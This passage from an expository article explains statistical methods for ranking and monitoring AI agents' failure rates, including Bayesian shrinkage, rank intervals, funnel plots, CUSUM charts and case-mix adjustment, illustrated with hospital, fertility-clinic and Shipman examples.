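Both orders are correct. C's ten interactions are compatible with a rate below 1% or above 8%, and the small chance of a very high rate pulls its estimate up. E's 2,000 interactions show that it is almost certainly somewhat worse than average, but not much worse. A buyer who cares about the number of failures in the next 1,000 tasks has a slight reason to prefer E, since the expected number is about 30 for E and 33 for C. A regulator who may act only against agents that are worse than average has a strong case against E and a weak one against C.

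### Choosing a rule for the order

The table below adds two more ways to order the agents. One is the expected share of the group that is safer than the agent, under the model. The other is the probability that the agent belongs to the worst tenth of the group, which in this example means a failure rate above 4.6%.

| Agent | Record | Estimated rate | Probability that the rate exceeds 2% | Expected share of the group that is safer | Probability of being in the worst tenth |
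|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 in 5 | 1.8% | 34% | 48% | 8% |
| B | 0 in 40 | 1.1% | 17% | 36% | 1.5% |
| C | 1 in 10 | 3.3% | 67% | 70% | 24% |
| D | 6 in 300 | 2.0% | 45% | 60% | 0.3% |
| E | 60 in 2,000 | 3.0% | 99.8% | 77% | under 0.1% |

The last column ranks E best and A, which has never failed, second worst. An agent with no record would have a 10% chance of being in the worst tenth, and five clean interactions have only reduced A's chance to 8%. E's record is long enough to practically rule out a place in the worst tenth. An inspector looking for extreme agents would learn more by testing A than by testing E.

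The columns rank the agents differently because the records differ in length. If all five agents had the same exposure, every column would rank them from fewest failures to most.

Statisticians choose between ranking rules by defining a loss function, which assigns a penalty to each kind of error, and finding the order with the lowest expected loss. The estimated rate, known as the posterior mean, minimises the expected squared error in the rate itself. It is the right basis for ranking when a buyer's costs rise in proportion to failures.

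To minimise error in the ranks rather than the rates, *Empirical Bayes Ranking Methods* (Laird and Louis, 1989) proposed calculating each unit's expected rank. If rank 1 is the safest, an agent's expected rank is 1 plus the sum of the probabilities that each other agent is safer. For example, E has a 52% probability of having a higher rate than C, even though C has the higher estimate. Expected rank depends on these probabilities and ignores how large the differences in rate are. *Loss Function Based Ranking in Two-Stage, Hierarchical Models* (Lin, Louis and colleagues, 2006) shows that expected rank minimises the squared difference between estimated and true ranks.

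Expected ranks also shrink, toward the middle of the table. An agent we know nothing about has an even chance of ranking above any other agent, so its expected rank in a table of 100 is 50.5. Laird and Louis recommend publishing these fractional values as well as whole-number ranks, so that readers can see when a table hardly separates the agents, as when all the expected ranks lie between 40 and 60.

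Their reanalysis of exam results from 18 British secondary schools shows how far shrinkage can move a rank. One school came first on the raw prediction for pupils with low verbal reasoning scores, at 36.1 points with a standard deviation of 12.6. It was a single-sex school with an unusually able intake, so the prediction for such pupils was largely an extrapolation. The shrunken prediction was 9.6 points, which would put the school 14th.

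If an inspector wants to separate the worst tenth of agents from the rest, the loss is the number of agents placed on the wrong side of the dividing line. Lin and colleagues prove that ranking agents by their probability of being beyond the line minimises this loss. Because the loss does not depend on the order within each side, they suggest a hybrid that divides the agents by this probability and then orders each group by expected rank. They found that expected ranks perform well under many losses, although the probability rule does better at the dividing line.

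Ordering by raw rates and ordering by statistical significance are common shortcuts, but both do worse. Lin and colleagues note that raw rates tend to send units with short records to the extremes, while significance tends to send those with long records there. C comes last by raw rate and E comes last by significance, in each case partly because of how much people have used it. Paddock, Ridgeway and colleagues (2006) point out in *Flexible Distributions for Triple-Goal Estimates in Two-Stage Hierarchical Models* that no single set of estimates can be the best one for the rates, the ranks and the spread of rates across the group all at once.

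### Limiting false accusations

Calling an agent one of the worst has consequences for its operator, so a regulator may regard a false accusation as worse than a missed bad agent. *Bayes rules for optimally using Bayesian hierarchical regression models in provider profiling* (Austin, 2008) derives decision rules for several losses of this kind in hospital report cards. In the simplest case, if a false accusation is four times as bad as a miss, the regulator should accuse an agent only when the probability that it belongs to the worst group is above 80%. In the example group, an agent with ten interactions would need four failures to pass that threshold, and C has only one.

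Gu and Koenker (2021), in *Invidious Comparisons*, instead limit the expected share of false accusations across the whole list. They also limit the list's length, and their rule minimises the number of bad units missed within those two limits. To apply it, the analyst sorts the units by their probability of being in the worst group and adds them, starting with the most probable, until the list is full or the next unit would push the expected share of false accusations over the maximum. With a 20% maximum, the list for the five agents would be empty, because even C, the strongest candidate, has a 76% chance of not belonging on it.

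Such a maximum matters because error rates are otherwise very high. Gu and Koenker consider a group in which real differences and measurement noise are normally distributed with equal variance, giving a reliability of 0.5. Of the units selected as the top tenth, 53% do not belong there. No selection rule can do better, because the calculation already assumes full knowledge of how the true values vary. Even when the real variance is five times the noise variance (a reliability of 0.83), 30% of the selected units do not belong.

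Gu and Koenker then applied their methods to 3,230 US dialysis centres, using the ratio of observed to expected deaths in 2004–2006. The official ratings give five stars to the best 22% of centres, or 711. If those 711 were chosen by raw mortality, an estimated 43% would not belong in the top 22%, and a standard shrinkage formula did no better. Shortening the list helped much more than changing the rule. A 20% limit on errors reduced the number of five-star centres from 711 to 230. Of the centres placed in the worst 4%, 54% would not belong there if ranked by raw mortality, compared with 52% under the best rule.

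Limiting false accusations means that more bad units go undetected. Gu and Koenker ran a simulation, based on data about Los Angeles teachers, that tried to find the worst 5% while keeping false accusations to 5% of the list. Even with perfect knowledge of how much teachers vary, the best rule found only 55% of the worst teachers. For an AI regulator, an agent's absence from such a list would be weak evidence that it is safe.

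### How uncertain ranks are

An agent's rank depends on every other agent's rate as well as its own, and most agents have rates close together. In the example group, half of the agents have underlying rates between 0.6% and 2.8%. Near the middle, a change of 0.1 percentage points moves an agent about 25 places in a table of 1,000. E's interval of 2.3% to 3.8% is narrow for a rate, but it covers the 68th to the 85th percentile, or about 170 places. C's interval covers the 18th to the 99th percentile.

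Marshall and Spiegelhalter (1998), in *Reliability of league tables of in vitro fertilisation clinics*, measured this uncertainty for 52 British clinics. They compared live birth rates per treatment, adjusted for the mix of patients, using 25,730 treatments started between April 1994 and March 1995. They drew a plausible true rate for each clinic from a normal distribution around its estimate, then ranked the clinics by these rates, and did this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of a clinic's 10,000 ranks formed the interval for its rank.

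Adjusted birth rates at the 52 clinics ranged from 4.9% to 23.7%, and the intervals for 18 clinics excluded the national average. Even so, only one clinic could confidently be placed in the bottom quarter and five in the top.

| Clinic | Treatments | Adjusted birth rate | Position from the bottom | What the rank interval showed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| King's College Hospital | 1,453 | 8.6% | 5th | In the bottom quarter |
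| Newham General | 68 | 13.0% | 20th | Anywhere from 3rd from the bottom to 3rd from the top |
| Bourne Hall | 1,315 | 14.1% | 25th | Between 15th and 36th |
| Southmead General | 82 | 21.5% | 47th | Not certain to be in the top half |

King's had a fairly definite rank because it had a large caseload and few clinics had rates as low as its own. Bourne Hall had almost as many treatments (1,315), but it was in the middle of the table, where many clinics had similar rates, so its rank was uncertain over a range of 22 places.

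Changes in rank were just as hard to interpret. Among 47 clinics with results for two successive years, Marshall and Spiegelhalter found convincing changes in birth rate at only five. Sheffield Fertility Centre dropped 22 places after its birth rate fell by 4.2 percentage points, which chance could explain. The two years' rankings had a correlation of 0.65, so the order contained real information, but not enough to support exact positions. Understanding Uncertainty's *What are the chances of successful fertility treatment?* repeated the exercise on data from 2007 and confidently placed eight clinics in the top quarter and two in the bottom quarter.

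Surgeons had much smaller caseloads, and the outcome was rarer. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter used the same kind of simulation on 17 of the 87 heart surgeons whom New York State named in its figures for 1990–1992. Each of the 17 had performed 222 to 762 bypass operations, and their adjusted death rates ranged from 1.0% to 5.5%. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter could confidently place only five surgeons in the upper or lower half of the list when they analysed each surgeon separately, and only two when they used a hierarchical model.

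Shrinkage can improve the estimates and still make the ranks less certain. It narrows each interval but also moves the estimates closer together, and in these examples the second effect was larger. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter found the same in conception rates among girls aged 13 to 15 across Scotland's Health Board areas.

Comparing two particular agents requires a different interval from finding one agent's place in the whole table. Two ordinary 95% intervals can overlap even when the difference between the agents is statistically significant. To compare pairs, Goldstein and Spiegelhalter use narrower intervals, designed so that two institutions differ significantly when their intervals do not overlap. With equal standard errors, each interval extends about 1.4 standard errors either side of the estimate instead of the usual two. They drew these intervals for 75 schools and colleges from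 a sample of 325, after adjusting for pupils' earlier exam results, and the intervals overlapped for about two thirds of all possible pairs.

The economists Mogstad, Romano, Shaikh and Wilhelm developed a way to turn pairwise comparisons into confidence intervals for ranks. *Opportunity-Sensitive Social Welfare* (2026), which uses it to rank societies, sets out the steps. The analyst first calculates intervals for the differences between all pairs, wide enough that there is a 95% probability that every interval contains the true difference. One agent counts as safer than another only if the interval for their difference lies entirely on one side of zero. If three agents in a table of 20 are demonstrably safer than a given agent and ten are demonstrably less safe, its rank must be between 4 and 10.

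The software package *csranks* (2024) applies this approach to countries' average scores in the 2018 PISA maths tests. The United Kingdom came 13th among the OECD countries, with a range from 7th to 23rd. When the ranges had to hold for every country at once, Germany's ran from 7th to 24th, while those for Mexico and Chile each contained only two ranks.

The method would give each of the five AI agents a range from first to fifth. D and E have by far the longest records, and their raw rates differ by one percentage point, but an ordinary 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.8 to 2.8 points. Allowing for all ten pairs would widen it. There is good evidence that E is worse than average, but these records don't show that it is worse than any particular one of the other agents.

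### Grades and ties

A publisher can give the same grade to agents that the data cannot separate. Official ratings of dialysis centres also use grades, but they put a fixed percentage of centres in each grade whether or not the data support the divisions. Gu and Koenker graded the centres in the same proportions over successive three-year periods. A centre in the lowest grade had an estimated 33% chance of staying there in the next period and a 35% chance of moving up to the middle grade. A centre in the top grade had a 44% chance of staying there.

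Alternatively, the number and size of the grades can depend on the evidence. Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters developed a method that balances the information in the grades against the expected frequency of ranking errors. They used it to grade 97 US employers on how much their responses to fictitious job applicants differed by race and by gender, and published the uncertainty about each employer beside its grade.

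To illustrate this balance, suppose a publisher gains one point for each pair of agents it grades in the right order, loses four points for each pair in the wrong order, and scores nothing for a tie. Placing two agents in different grades then raises the expected score only if the publisher is more than 80% sure of their order. For the five agents, the expected score is highest with A, B and D in the better of two grades and C and E in the worse. The six comparisons between the grades have an average 81% chance of being right. If the publisher loses nine points for each wrong order instead of four, the best choice is to give all five agents the same grade.

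The second result holds even though there is a 93% probability that E is worse than B. A, C and D must each be given a grade too, and any grade boundary between B and E would also separate some of them from agents they may well match. Grades therefore discard some justified comparisons, so a buyer choosing between B and E should be able to look up the probability that E is worse.

Grades also have cutoffs, and an agent just below a cutoff may be practically the same as one just above it. In a commentary printed with the fertility-clinic study, Colin Sanderson and Martin McKee suggested avoiding this problem by listing institutions in another order, such as by location, with each institution's rate and a prominent interval beside its name. For readers who insist on ranks, they proposed printing the ranks from several recent years side by side to show how unstable they are.

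### How a ranking changes the next one

Published ranks influence who uses an agent, and that use produces the next round of data. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter describe this effect in schools. If pupils choose a school for its past results, the school can select from more applicants. This changes its intake and that of its competitors, so the old comparison may no longer hold. The results are also out of date, because the A-level results available to a pupil entering a school or college come from a group at least three years ahead. An operator can replace an AI agent's model several times in that period.

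The larger problem with short records is that some stop growing. An agent with an underlying failure rate of 1%, half the group average, has about a 10% chance of failing at least once in its first ten interactions. If it fails once, its record is the same as C's and its estimate is 3.3%. Another 40 interactions without a failure would lower the estimate to 2%, but if buyers avoid agents with above-average estimates, those interactions never happen and the estimate can stay too high permanently. A dangerous agent that starts with a clean record keeps its users, so its estimate tends to rise as it fails.

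This process can also create a false pattern across the whole table. Among the 1,000 identical agents described earlier, each with an underlying rate of 2% and ten interactions, 183 had at least one failure. If users abandon those 183 and give the other 817 another 100 tasks each, the abandoned agents will have a combined failure rate of about 11%, and the others will have a rate of 1.8%. An analyst who shrank short records towards the average for short records, as Silber and colleagues proposed for small hospitals, would wrongly conclude that little-used agents are far more dangerous. The combined failure rate across all the tasks is still 2%.

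One remedy is to keep giving some work to agents with short records. Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, assigns each agent tasks in proportion to the probability that it is the safest. For each task, a computer draws a failure rate for every agent from the hierarchical model's distribution for that agent. It gives the task to the agent with the lowest draw, then updates that agent's record with the result. Draws for agents with short records vary widely, so they are sometimes the lowest. As evidence builds up, the work concentrates on the agents that are probably safest.

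With the five agents' current records, Thompson sampling would send about 53 of every 100 tasks to B, 32 to A, and 7 each to C and D. E would get almost none, because its record is long enough to show that it is very unlikely to be the safest. A buyer who always chose the lowest estimate would send all 100 tasks to B, at least until B failed. Thompson sampling still gives C some tasks, and the results could show that its one failure was bad luck.

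In exchange for that chance, Thompson sampling would lead to an expected 1.6 failures over 100 tasks, compared with 1.1 if all of them went to B. If a failure is a late refund, the extra half a failure may be acceptable for the chance to find a safer agent. If a failure is an injury, the people exposed to the added risk may not be the ones who benefit from what is learned, and standard Thompson sampling gives an injury no special weight. To guard against injuries, it would have to exclude any agent whose failure rate could plausibly be unacceptable, and with records this short, that could exclude nearly all the agents it was meant to help. The alternative is to test agents where a failure cannot harm anyone, such as in a simulation or with a person approving every action, although the results may not fully apply to unsupervised work.

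Single buyers also have little reason to pay this cost. If a company needs an agent for one short project, learning that C is better than it looks helps every later buyer but not the company itself. A marketplace or large operator that assigns many tasks can recover the cost over time, so it is better placed to run such trials than the individual users whose choices make up most records.

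## Funnel plots and charts that follow a record over time

Many decisions about agents do not need a ranking. An inspector with time for ten visits needs to know which agents look unusual, and an operator needs to know whether an agent has become worse since last month. To find unusual agents, statisticians use a funnel plot, which shows each agent's raw failure rate against its exposure, with limits that narrow as exposure grows. *Funnel plots for comparing institutional performance* (Spiegelhalter, 2004) recommended these plots for comparing institutions. They are now standard in Britain's National Health Service (NHS), according to the University of Cambridge's *Methods for Comparing Clinical Outcomes across Institutions*.

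### Building the funnel

The analyst chooses a target rate, which can be the group average or an outside standard, and draws it as a horizontal line on a chart with exposure on the horizontal axis. For each level of exposure, the binomial formula gives the failure counts that an agent exactly on target would likely have. The 95% limits cut off the most extreme 2.5% of outcomes at each end, and the 99.8% limits cut off the most extreme 0.1% at each end. On long records, these limits are about two and three standard errors from the target. They depend only on the target and the exposure, so the analyst can draw them before seeing any results.

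With a target of 2%, the upper limits for the five agents are as follows.

| Agent | Record | Failures expected at 2% | Failures needed to exceed the 95% limit | Failures needed to exceed the 99.8% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 in 5 | 0.1 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 0 in 40 | 0.8 | 4 | 6 |
| C | 1 in 10 | 0.2 | 2 | 3 |
| D | 6 in 300 | 6 | 12 | 16 |
| E | 60 in 2,000 | 40 | 54 | 62 |

C is inside the limits, because an agent with a 2% failure rate has an 18% chance of one or more failures in ten interactions. E is outside the 95% limit. Its standard error at the target is √(0.02 × 0.98/2,000), or 0.31 percentage points, so its 3% rate is 3.2 standard errors above the target. Whether E is also outside the 99.8% limit depends on the formula. E is just inside the exact binomial limit but just outside the common approximation of 3.09 standard errors, so a publisher should choose the formula before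 looking at the results.

A and B have too few interactions to stand out as unusually safe. Even an agent with no failures needs 183 interactions to fall below the lower 95% limit and 342 to fall below the lower 99.8% limit.

A funnel plot does not rank the agents inside its limits, because chance alone could explain their distance from the target. This follows Walter Shewhart, the industrial statistician who invented control charts. He distinguished common-cause variation, which a stable process always produces, from special-cause variation, which has a particular explanation that someone can look for. Mohammed and colleagues (2001), in *Shewhart's Forgotten Lessons*, retell his example of Robert Millikan's measurements of the charge of an electron. The measurements varied despite Millikan's efforts, but all fell within the control limits, so it would have been absurd to call some better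 than others.

The comparison is imperfect, since Millikan was measuring one quantity, whereas agents inside the limits may have different failure rates.

### False alarms across many agents

Suppose again that 1,000 agents all have an underlying rate of 2%. With long records, up to 50 will fall outside the 95% limits and up to two outside the 99.8% limits, about half of them on the dangerous side. With ten interactions each, 16 will exceed the upper 95% limit and about one the upper 99.8% limit.

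The drawback of the wider limits is that an agent with a 6% failure rate and ten interactions has only a 2% chance of exceeding the upper limit, down from 12%.

In real plots, the points outside the limits are a mixture of false alarms and real differences. Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues (2012), in *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation*, plotted one-year changes in the rate of MRSA, a drug-resistant bloodstream infection, at 168 NHS trusts, the organisations that run hospitals. Sixteen trusts were outside the 95% limits, and chance alone would have put about eight there. They also criticise HealthGrades, an American rating system that used 90% limits and gave one star to about 10–15% of hospitals and five stars to another 10–15%. Chance would put 5% in each group, so between a third and a half of the hospitals given one or five stars were probably ordinary.

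### When too many agents fall outside

Sometimes far more than 5% of the points lie outside the 95% limits because agents vary more than chance alone would produce around one common rate. This is called over-dispersion. In data from 41 hospitals treating acute heart disease, *Outlier identification and monitoring of institutional or clinician performance* found several outliers. After a correction for over-dispersion, only two hospitals remained outside the limits, one worse and one better.

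Spiegelhalter and his co-authors describe two corrections. The multiplicative correction starts from each agent's z-score, its distance from the target in standard errors. The average squared z-score, φ, should be about 1 if agents differ from the target only by chance. If φ is larger, the analyst multiplies every standard error by √φ. Before computing φ, the analyst pulls in the extreme z-scores, for example by setting the top tenth equal to the 90th percentile and the bottom tenth equal to the 10th, so that the worst agents don't widen the limits meant to catch them.

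The additive correction assumes that agents' underlying rates vary with a standard deviation of τ, so it replaces the standard error s with √(s² + τ²). The 95% limits therefore never come closer to the target than about 2τ, however long an agent's record is.

In the example group, with its mean of 2% and strength of 50, τ is about 2 percentage points. If most agents have 100 interactions, φ is about 2.9. The corrections have very different effects on C and E:

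| Agent | Uncorrected z-score | Multiplicative correction | Additive correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1.8 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| E | 3.2 | 1.9 | 0.5 |

Both corrections bring E inside the 95% limits, but the additive one makes it look thoroughly ordinary. It hardly affects C, because most of the uncertainty about C comes from its short record. (It also puts the lower limit below zero, so that no agent could ever look unusually safe. Spiegelhalter and colleagues reduce this kind of problem by first transforming the rates to a more symmetrical scale.)

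Spiegelhalter and colleagues generally prefer the additive version because the spread of results often stops narrowing among the largest institutions. The choice can change which institutions stand out. They plotted deaths after emergency admission in the third quarter of 2006 for 168 trusts, including Mid Staffordshire, where a later investigation found sustained excess mortality. Of the two corrections, only the additive one left Mid Staffordshire outside the 99.8% limits.

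### Allowance or excuse

E's corrected score of 0.5 agrees with the hierarchical model, in which E is almost certainly worse than average but so are many other agents. Whether an inspector should leave E off the list for that reason depends on why the agents differ.

One explanation is that the agents do different work. If E handles more disputed refunds than other agents and the records don't show it, a 2% target is unfair to E, and widening the limits allows for the missing information. If the records do show what makes the work hard, it is better to adjust the number of failures expected from E.

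The other explanation is that some agents are less safe. In that case, the additive correction measures how much safety varies and then treats that much variation as acceptable, so the limits widen as the number of dangerous agents grows. *Using funnel plots in public health surveillance* argues that analysts should look for missing explanations first and use statistical correction only as a last resort, because over-dispersion shows that they do not yet understand the process.

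Dutch intensive care units inside a funnel plot's limits still differed in mortality. In *Mortality differences between ICUs that are regarded as 'in control'*, Termorshuizen, Brinkman and colleagues (2026) studied 759,498 admissions to 88 units over 11 years. For two patients with the same recorded risk at two randomly chosen units, they compared the odds of death at the worse unit with those at the better one. Among units inside the 95% limits for the year, the median ratio was 1.13. Among units inside the 99.8% limits, widened for over-dispersion, it was 1.20, nearly the same as for all units together (1.21). Some units were on the high-mortality side of the funnel year after year without leaving it. These differences are too persistent to be chance, but they may partly reflect patients' unrecorded illnesses, since the researchers did not investigate the causes.

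A publisher can draw both sets of limits and say which agents lie between them, as E does. The additive correction has little justification when the target is an outside safety standard rather than the group average, because whether an agent exceeds a maximum failure rate of 2% doesn't depend on how many others do.

### Charts that accumulate evidence

A funnel plot of the whole record reacts slowly when an agent gets worse, because it averages recent failures with everything before them. Redrawing it each month for the latest interactions tests each agent repeatedly, and a good agent tested often enough will eventually get a bad result by chance.

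The cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, deals with both problems. Steiner, Cook and colleagues (2000), in *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts*, developed a version that gives every patient an individual expected risk. The chart starts at zero, and after interaction t its value is

X(t) = max(0, X(t − 1) + m(t)),

where m(t) is the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio for that interaction. For a chart that looks for a rise from 2% to 6%, a failure adds ln(0.06/0.02), or 1.10. An interaction without a failure adds ln(0.94/0.98), or −0.042. It therefore takes 27 clean interactions to cancel one failure completely. The chart signals when it passes a limit, which is 3 in this run:

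| Interactions | Failures | Chart value at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1–29 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 | 1 | 1.10 |
| 31–44 | 0 | 0.52 |
| 45 | 1 | 1.61 |
| 46–54 | 0 | 1.24 |
| 55 | 1 | 2.34 |
| 56–62 | 0 | 2.05 |
| 63 | 1 | 3.14, signal |

With this limit, an agent that stays at 2% will produce a false alarm about once every 1,300 interactions, and an agent with a 6% rate will trigger an alarm after about 90 on average. That works well for one agent, but 1,000 average agents handling 100 interactions a month each would produce about 75 false alarms every month. A higher limit would produce fewer false alarms but delay the true ones.

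The sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed during the Second World War, adds up the same scores but lets the total go below zero. The test ends when the total reaches an upper or lower boundary. If the tester accepts a 5% chance of flagging a 2% agent and a 10% chance of clearing a 6% agent, the upper boundary is ln(0.90/0.05), or 2.89, and the lower is ln(0.10/0.95), or −2.25. An agent with a clean record needs 55 interactions to reach the lower boundary and pass, so B's 40 are not quite enough.

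E would pass the test easily. The test compares only two rates, 2% and 6%, and E's 3% fits the lower one much better, so its full record gives a total of about −15. An agent can pass because it is not very dangerous even when there is good evidence that it is worse than average.

The test is less suitable for watching an agent indefinitely, because early clean interactions can offset later failures. In the run above, the first 29 clean interactions would have taken the total to −1.21, and the four failures would then have raised it only to 1.94, without triggering an alarm. Steiner and Woodall (2016), in *Debate*, call this problem building up credit. They simulated surgeons whose patients died at the expected 10% rate until six died in a row, at patients 94 to 99. At patient 100, the CUSUM was over its limit in every simulation, while a chart of expected minus observed deaths, which has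 the same weakness as the test, was over its limit in 32%.

The CUSUM was much worse at catching a small change. When the death rate rose from 10% to 12.5% after the hundredth patient, the CUSUM was, a hundred patients later, over its limit in only 12% of simulations.

### Bristol and Shipman

Two British scandals led researchers to ask how soon such charts could have raised an alarm. Babies died after heart surgery at the Bristol Royal Infirmary, and Harold Shipman, a family doctor, killed more than 200 of his patients between 1975 and 1998.

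*Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests* (Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues, 2003) applied the sequential test to deaths of Bristol patients under one year old between 1984 and 1995. It found that the test could have raised an alarm once the 1991 national register of heart surgery had appeared. For Shipman, the alarm could have come in 1985 or not until 1997, depending on the data source and the comparison group. The paper also tested a team of adult heart surgeons in London and found no significant difference between their results and those expected.

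The earlier detection date for Shipman was 13 years before his arrest, although he had already killed about 64 people by then. In *Shipman's statistical legacy*, Spiegelhalter and Best (2004) call this detection theoretical because nobody had data on the death rates of individual family doctors' patients. They also note that testing the method on one known murderer does not show how many innocent doctors it would accuse.

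Aylin, Best and colleagues (2003), in *Following Shipman*, therefore ran CUSUM charts on 1,009 family doctors for 1993–1999, with an adjustment for over-dispersion. The charts flagged 33 doctors when the threshold was designed to detect a rise of two standard deviations in mortality, and 12 when it was designed to detect a rise of four. Shipman was in both groups. A witness statement to the Thirlwall Inquiry, a later British inquiry into the deaths of babies at a hospital, estimates that the charts would have flagged him about 18 months before anyone raised concerns.

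So even the stricter threshold flagged 11 other doctors along with the one murderer. If the same proportions held for the roughly 27,000 family doctors in England and Wales, the stricter threshold would flag about 320 and the looser one nearly 900.

*An investigation into GPs with high patient mortality rates* (Billett, Kendall and Old, 2005) followed up five of the 11. All five did have high death rates for their patients' age and sex, between 45% and 139% above the local average. More than a third of the deaths had occurred in nursing homes, compared with about a tenth nationally, and the researchers thought this was the likely explanation. Two experienced doctors reviewed the notes of 153 patients and found no evidence of poor care, but in 39 cases the notes contained too little information for either reviewer to be confident about signing the death certificate. The chart had detected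 a real difference, but finding an innocent explanation for it took a long and expensive investigation.

English hospitals later used CUSUM charts on live data. *National hospital mortality surveillance system* (Cecil, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2018) counted 860 alerts between 2007 and 2016. In a sample from 2011–2013, the regulator had pursued 154 alerts with the hospitals, which found care they could improve in 69% of these cases and failings that might have affected patients' outcomes in 25%. Those figures are hard to interpret without similar reviews at hospitals that had no alert, since a careful reader of patients' notes can usually find something to improve. A median of 15 weeks passed between the chart crossing its threshold and the letter to the hospital, and a busy AI agent could complete thousands of tasks in that time.

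### Records that span a model update

All these charts assume that the old part of a record is relevant to the agent now in use. When an operator replaces the underlying model, the failure rate may change suddenly. The analyst can then keep the whole record, reset it to zero, or count each old interaction as a fraction of a new one.

Suppose that E gets a new model and then completes 50 interactions. Using the same group mean and strength as before, the three choices give these estimates of its failure rate:

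| Record since the update | Keep everything | Count old interactions at one tenth | Reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 failures in 50 | 2.9% | 2.3% | 1.0% |
| 5 failures in 50 | 3.1% | 4.0% | 6.0% |

Keeping the full record almost hides the five new failures. Resetting it makes the estimate responsive, but discards 2,000 interactions that may be good evidence if the update changed very little. Discounting is a compromise, and the right fraction depends on how much failure rates usually change when operators update similar agents. An analyst could estimate that fraction from records of many past updates, but without them one tenth is a guess.

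Surgeons change more gradually, but a similar argument applies to them. *Cumulative risk adjusted mortality chart for detecting changes in death rate* (Poloniecki and colleagues, 1998) argued that a patient's chances of survival should be calculated from the surgeon's most recent results. A common way to do this is an exponentially weighted average, which slightly reduces the weight of every past result when a new one arrives. If the weight falls by 1% per interaction, even an endless record has a total weight of only 100 interactions. That is enough to follow large changes, but it would discard most of the evidence that E is worse than average.

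A CUSUM does not need to be reset to detect a harmful update. If an agent has 40 failures in 2,000 interactions and a new model then raises its failure rate to 6%, its total record would typically take about 360 more interactions to exceed the 95% funnel limit. The CUSUM would signal after about 90 on average, because clean interactions before the update cannot take it below zero. It would signal sooner if it was already above zero at the update.

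Restarting a chart matters more when its value is already high. Steiner and Woodall say that users normally restart a chart after it signals and they have investigated the cause. If every update restarted the chart, an operator whose agent's chart had reached 2.5 could avoid an alarm by releasing a trivial change. A regulator could prevent this by keeping one chart for the deployment across all its updates and another for the current version.

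A chart restarted after an update also needs a reliable baseline. The English government set hospitals' MRSA targets from their case counts in a single year, 2003–2004. Taunton and Somerset NHS Trust happened to have only 23 cases that year, after 37 the year before. It then had 40, 41 and 38, and failed its target in three of the next four years. An operator who sets an agent's baseline from its first 50 interactions after an update risks the same mistake. Spiegelhalter and colleagues recommend setting the baseline from several periods or, if there is only one, shrinking it towards the group average.

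When many deployments receive the same update, pooling their results can reveal a problem much sooner. If the new model raises the failure rate to 6% everywhere, 100 deployments will together produce 90 interactions before most of them have completed a second one, so a pooled chart could signal almost immediately. Pooling would help much less with a fault that affects only a few deployments, such as a new model misusing a tool that the others don't have.

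## Adjusting for the difficulty of the work

An agent can fall outside a funnel plot's limits because its tasks are harder than other agents'. Agents F and G, for example, have each done 1,000 tasks, but F's were mostly easy and G's were mostly hard.

| Agent | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 9 failures in 900 (1%) | 10 failures in 100 (10%) | 19 failures in 1,000 (1.9%) |
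| G | 1 failure in 200 (0.5%) | 64 failures in 800 (8%) | 65 failures in 1,000 (6.5%) |

G has the lower failure rate on both kinds of task, but its overall rate is more than three times F's. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. *Developing a summary hospital mortality index* (Campbell, Jacques and colleagues, 2012) found an example in data on 36.5 million admissions to English hospitals. At every age above 14, women were less likely than men to die in hospital or within 30 days of leaving. Yet the overall death rate was 4.5% for women and 4.2% for men, because a much larger share of the women were old.

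An agent's case mix is the make-up of its work, including its difficulty. Records of coding agents suggest that case mix matters a good deal. In *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026), software projects accepted 84.0% of the code changes that agents proposed for routine chores, but only 55.4% of those meant to make software run faster. This gap was larger than the differences between agents on most types of task. Acceptance rates also differ between agents on the same type of task. In *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026), which covers 33,596 proposals, projects accepted 61% of GitHub Copilot's documentation changes, compared with 84% for all agents together. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) found that OpenAI's Codex had the highest acceptance rate on most types of task. A rejected proposal is not a safety failure, but safety records would need the same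 breakdown by task.

### Observed and expected failures

The usual adjustment compares an agent's failures with the number that an average agent would have had on the same tasks. Suppose that the whole group of agents fails on 1% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones. The expected numbers are then

F: 900 × 1% + 100 × 10% = 9 + 10 = 19

G: 200 × 1% + 800 × 10% = 2 + 80 = 82.

Indirect standardisation divides an agent's observed failures by the number expected from an average agent on the same tasks. The ratio is 19/19 = 1.00 for F and 65/82 = 0.79 for G, so F did as well as an average agent would have done on its tasks, and G had about a fifth fewer failures than expected.

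The ratios are still uncertain, with 95% intervals of 0.60 to 1.56 for F and 0.61 to 1.01 for G if the failures are treated as Poisson counts. The adjustment therefore removes the evidence that G is worse than F, but does not show that G is better.

The adjustment can greatly change the position of an agent with a short record. Agent C had one failure in ten interactions. If all ten were hard tasks, the expected number of failures was 1.0 and C was average. If all ten were easy, the expected number was 0.1 and C's ratio of observed to expected failures is 10. A hierarchical model with a prior worth one expected failure would shrink that ratio to (1 + 1)/(1 + 0.1), or 1.8, and would leave the ratio for hard tasks at 1.0. Agent A's five clean interactions would give an estimate of 0.95 if the tasks were easy. The estimate would be lower, at 0.67, if they were hard, because a clean record on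 hard tasks is better evidence of safety.

### A predicted risk for each task

Two categories are rarely enough, and a table with a cell for every combination of task features soon has too few tasks in each cell. A regression model instead gives each task its own predicted probability of failure, p. The usual form is logistic:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Each x describes a feature of the task, and each b is how much that feature adds to the log-odds of failure. The analyst estimates the b's from all agents' tasks together, calculates p for every task an agent did, and adds up the p's to get that agent's expected number of failures.

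In the example, moving from an easy task to a hard one multiplies the odds of failure by 11. Suppose a hostile user, someone trying to make the agent misbehave, doubles those odds. With a hostile user, the predicted risk on a hard task rises from 10% to 18.2%. An agent with 100 hard tasks, half of them with hostile users, would have 50 × 10% + 50 × 18.2%, or about 14 expected failures, compared with 10 if none of the users were hostile.

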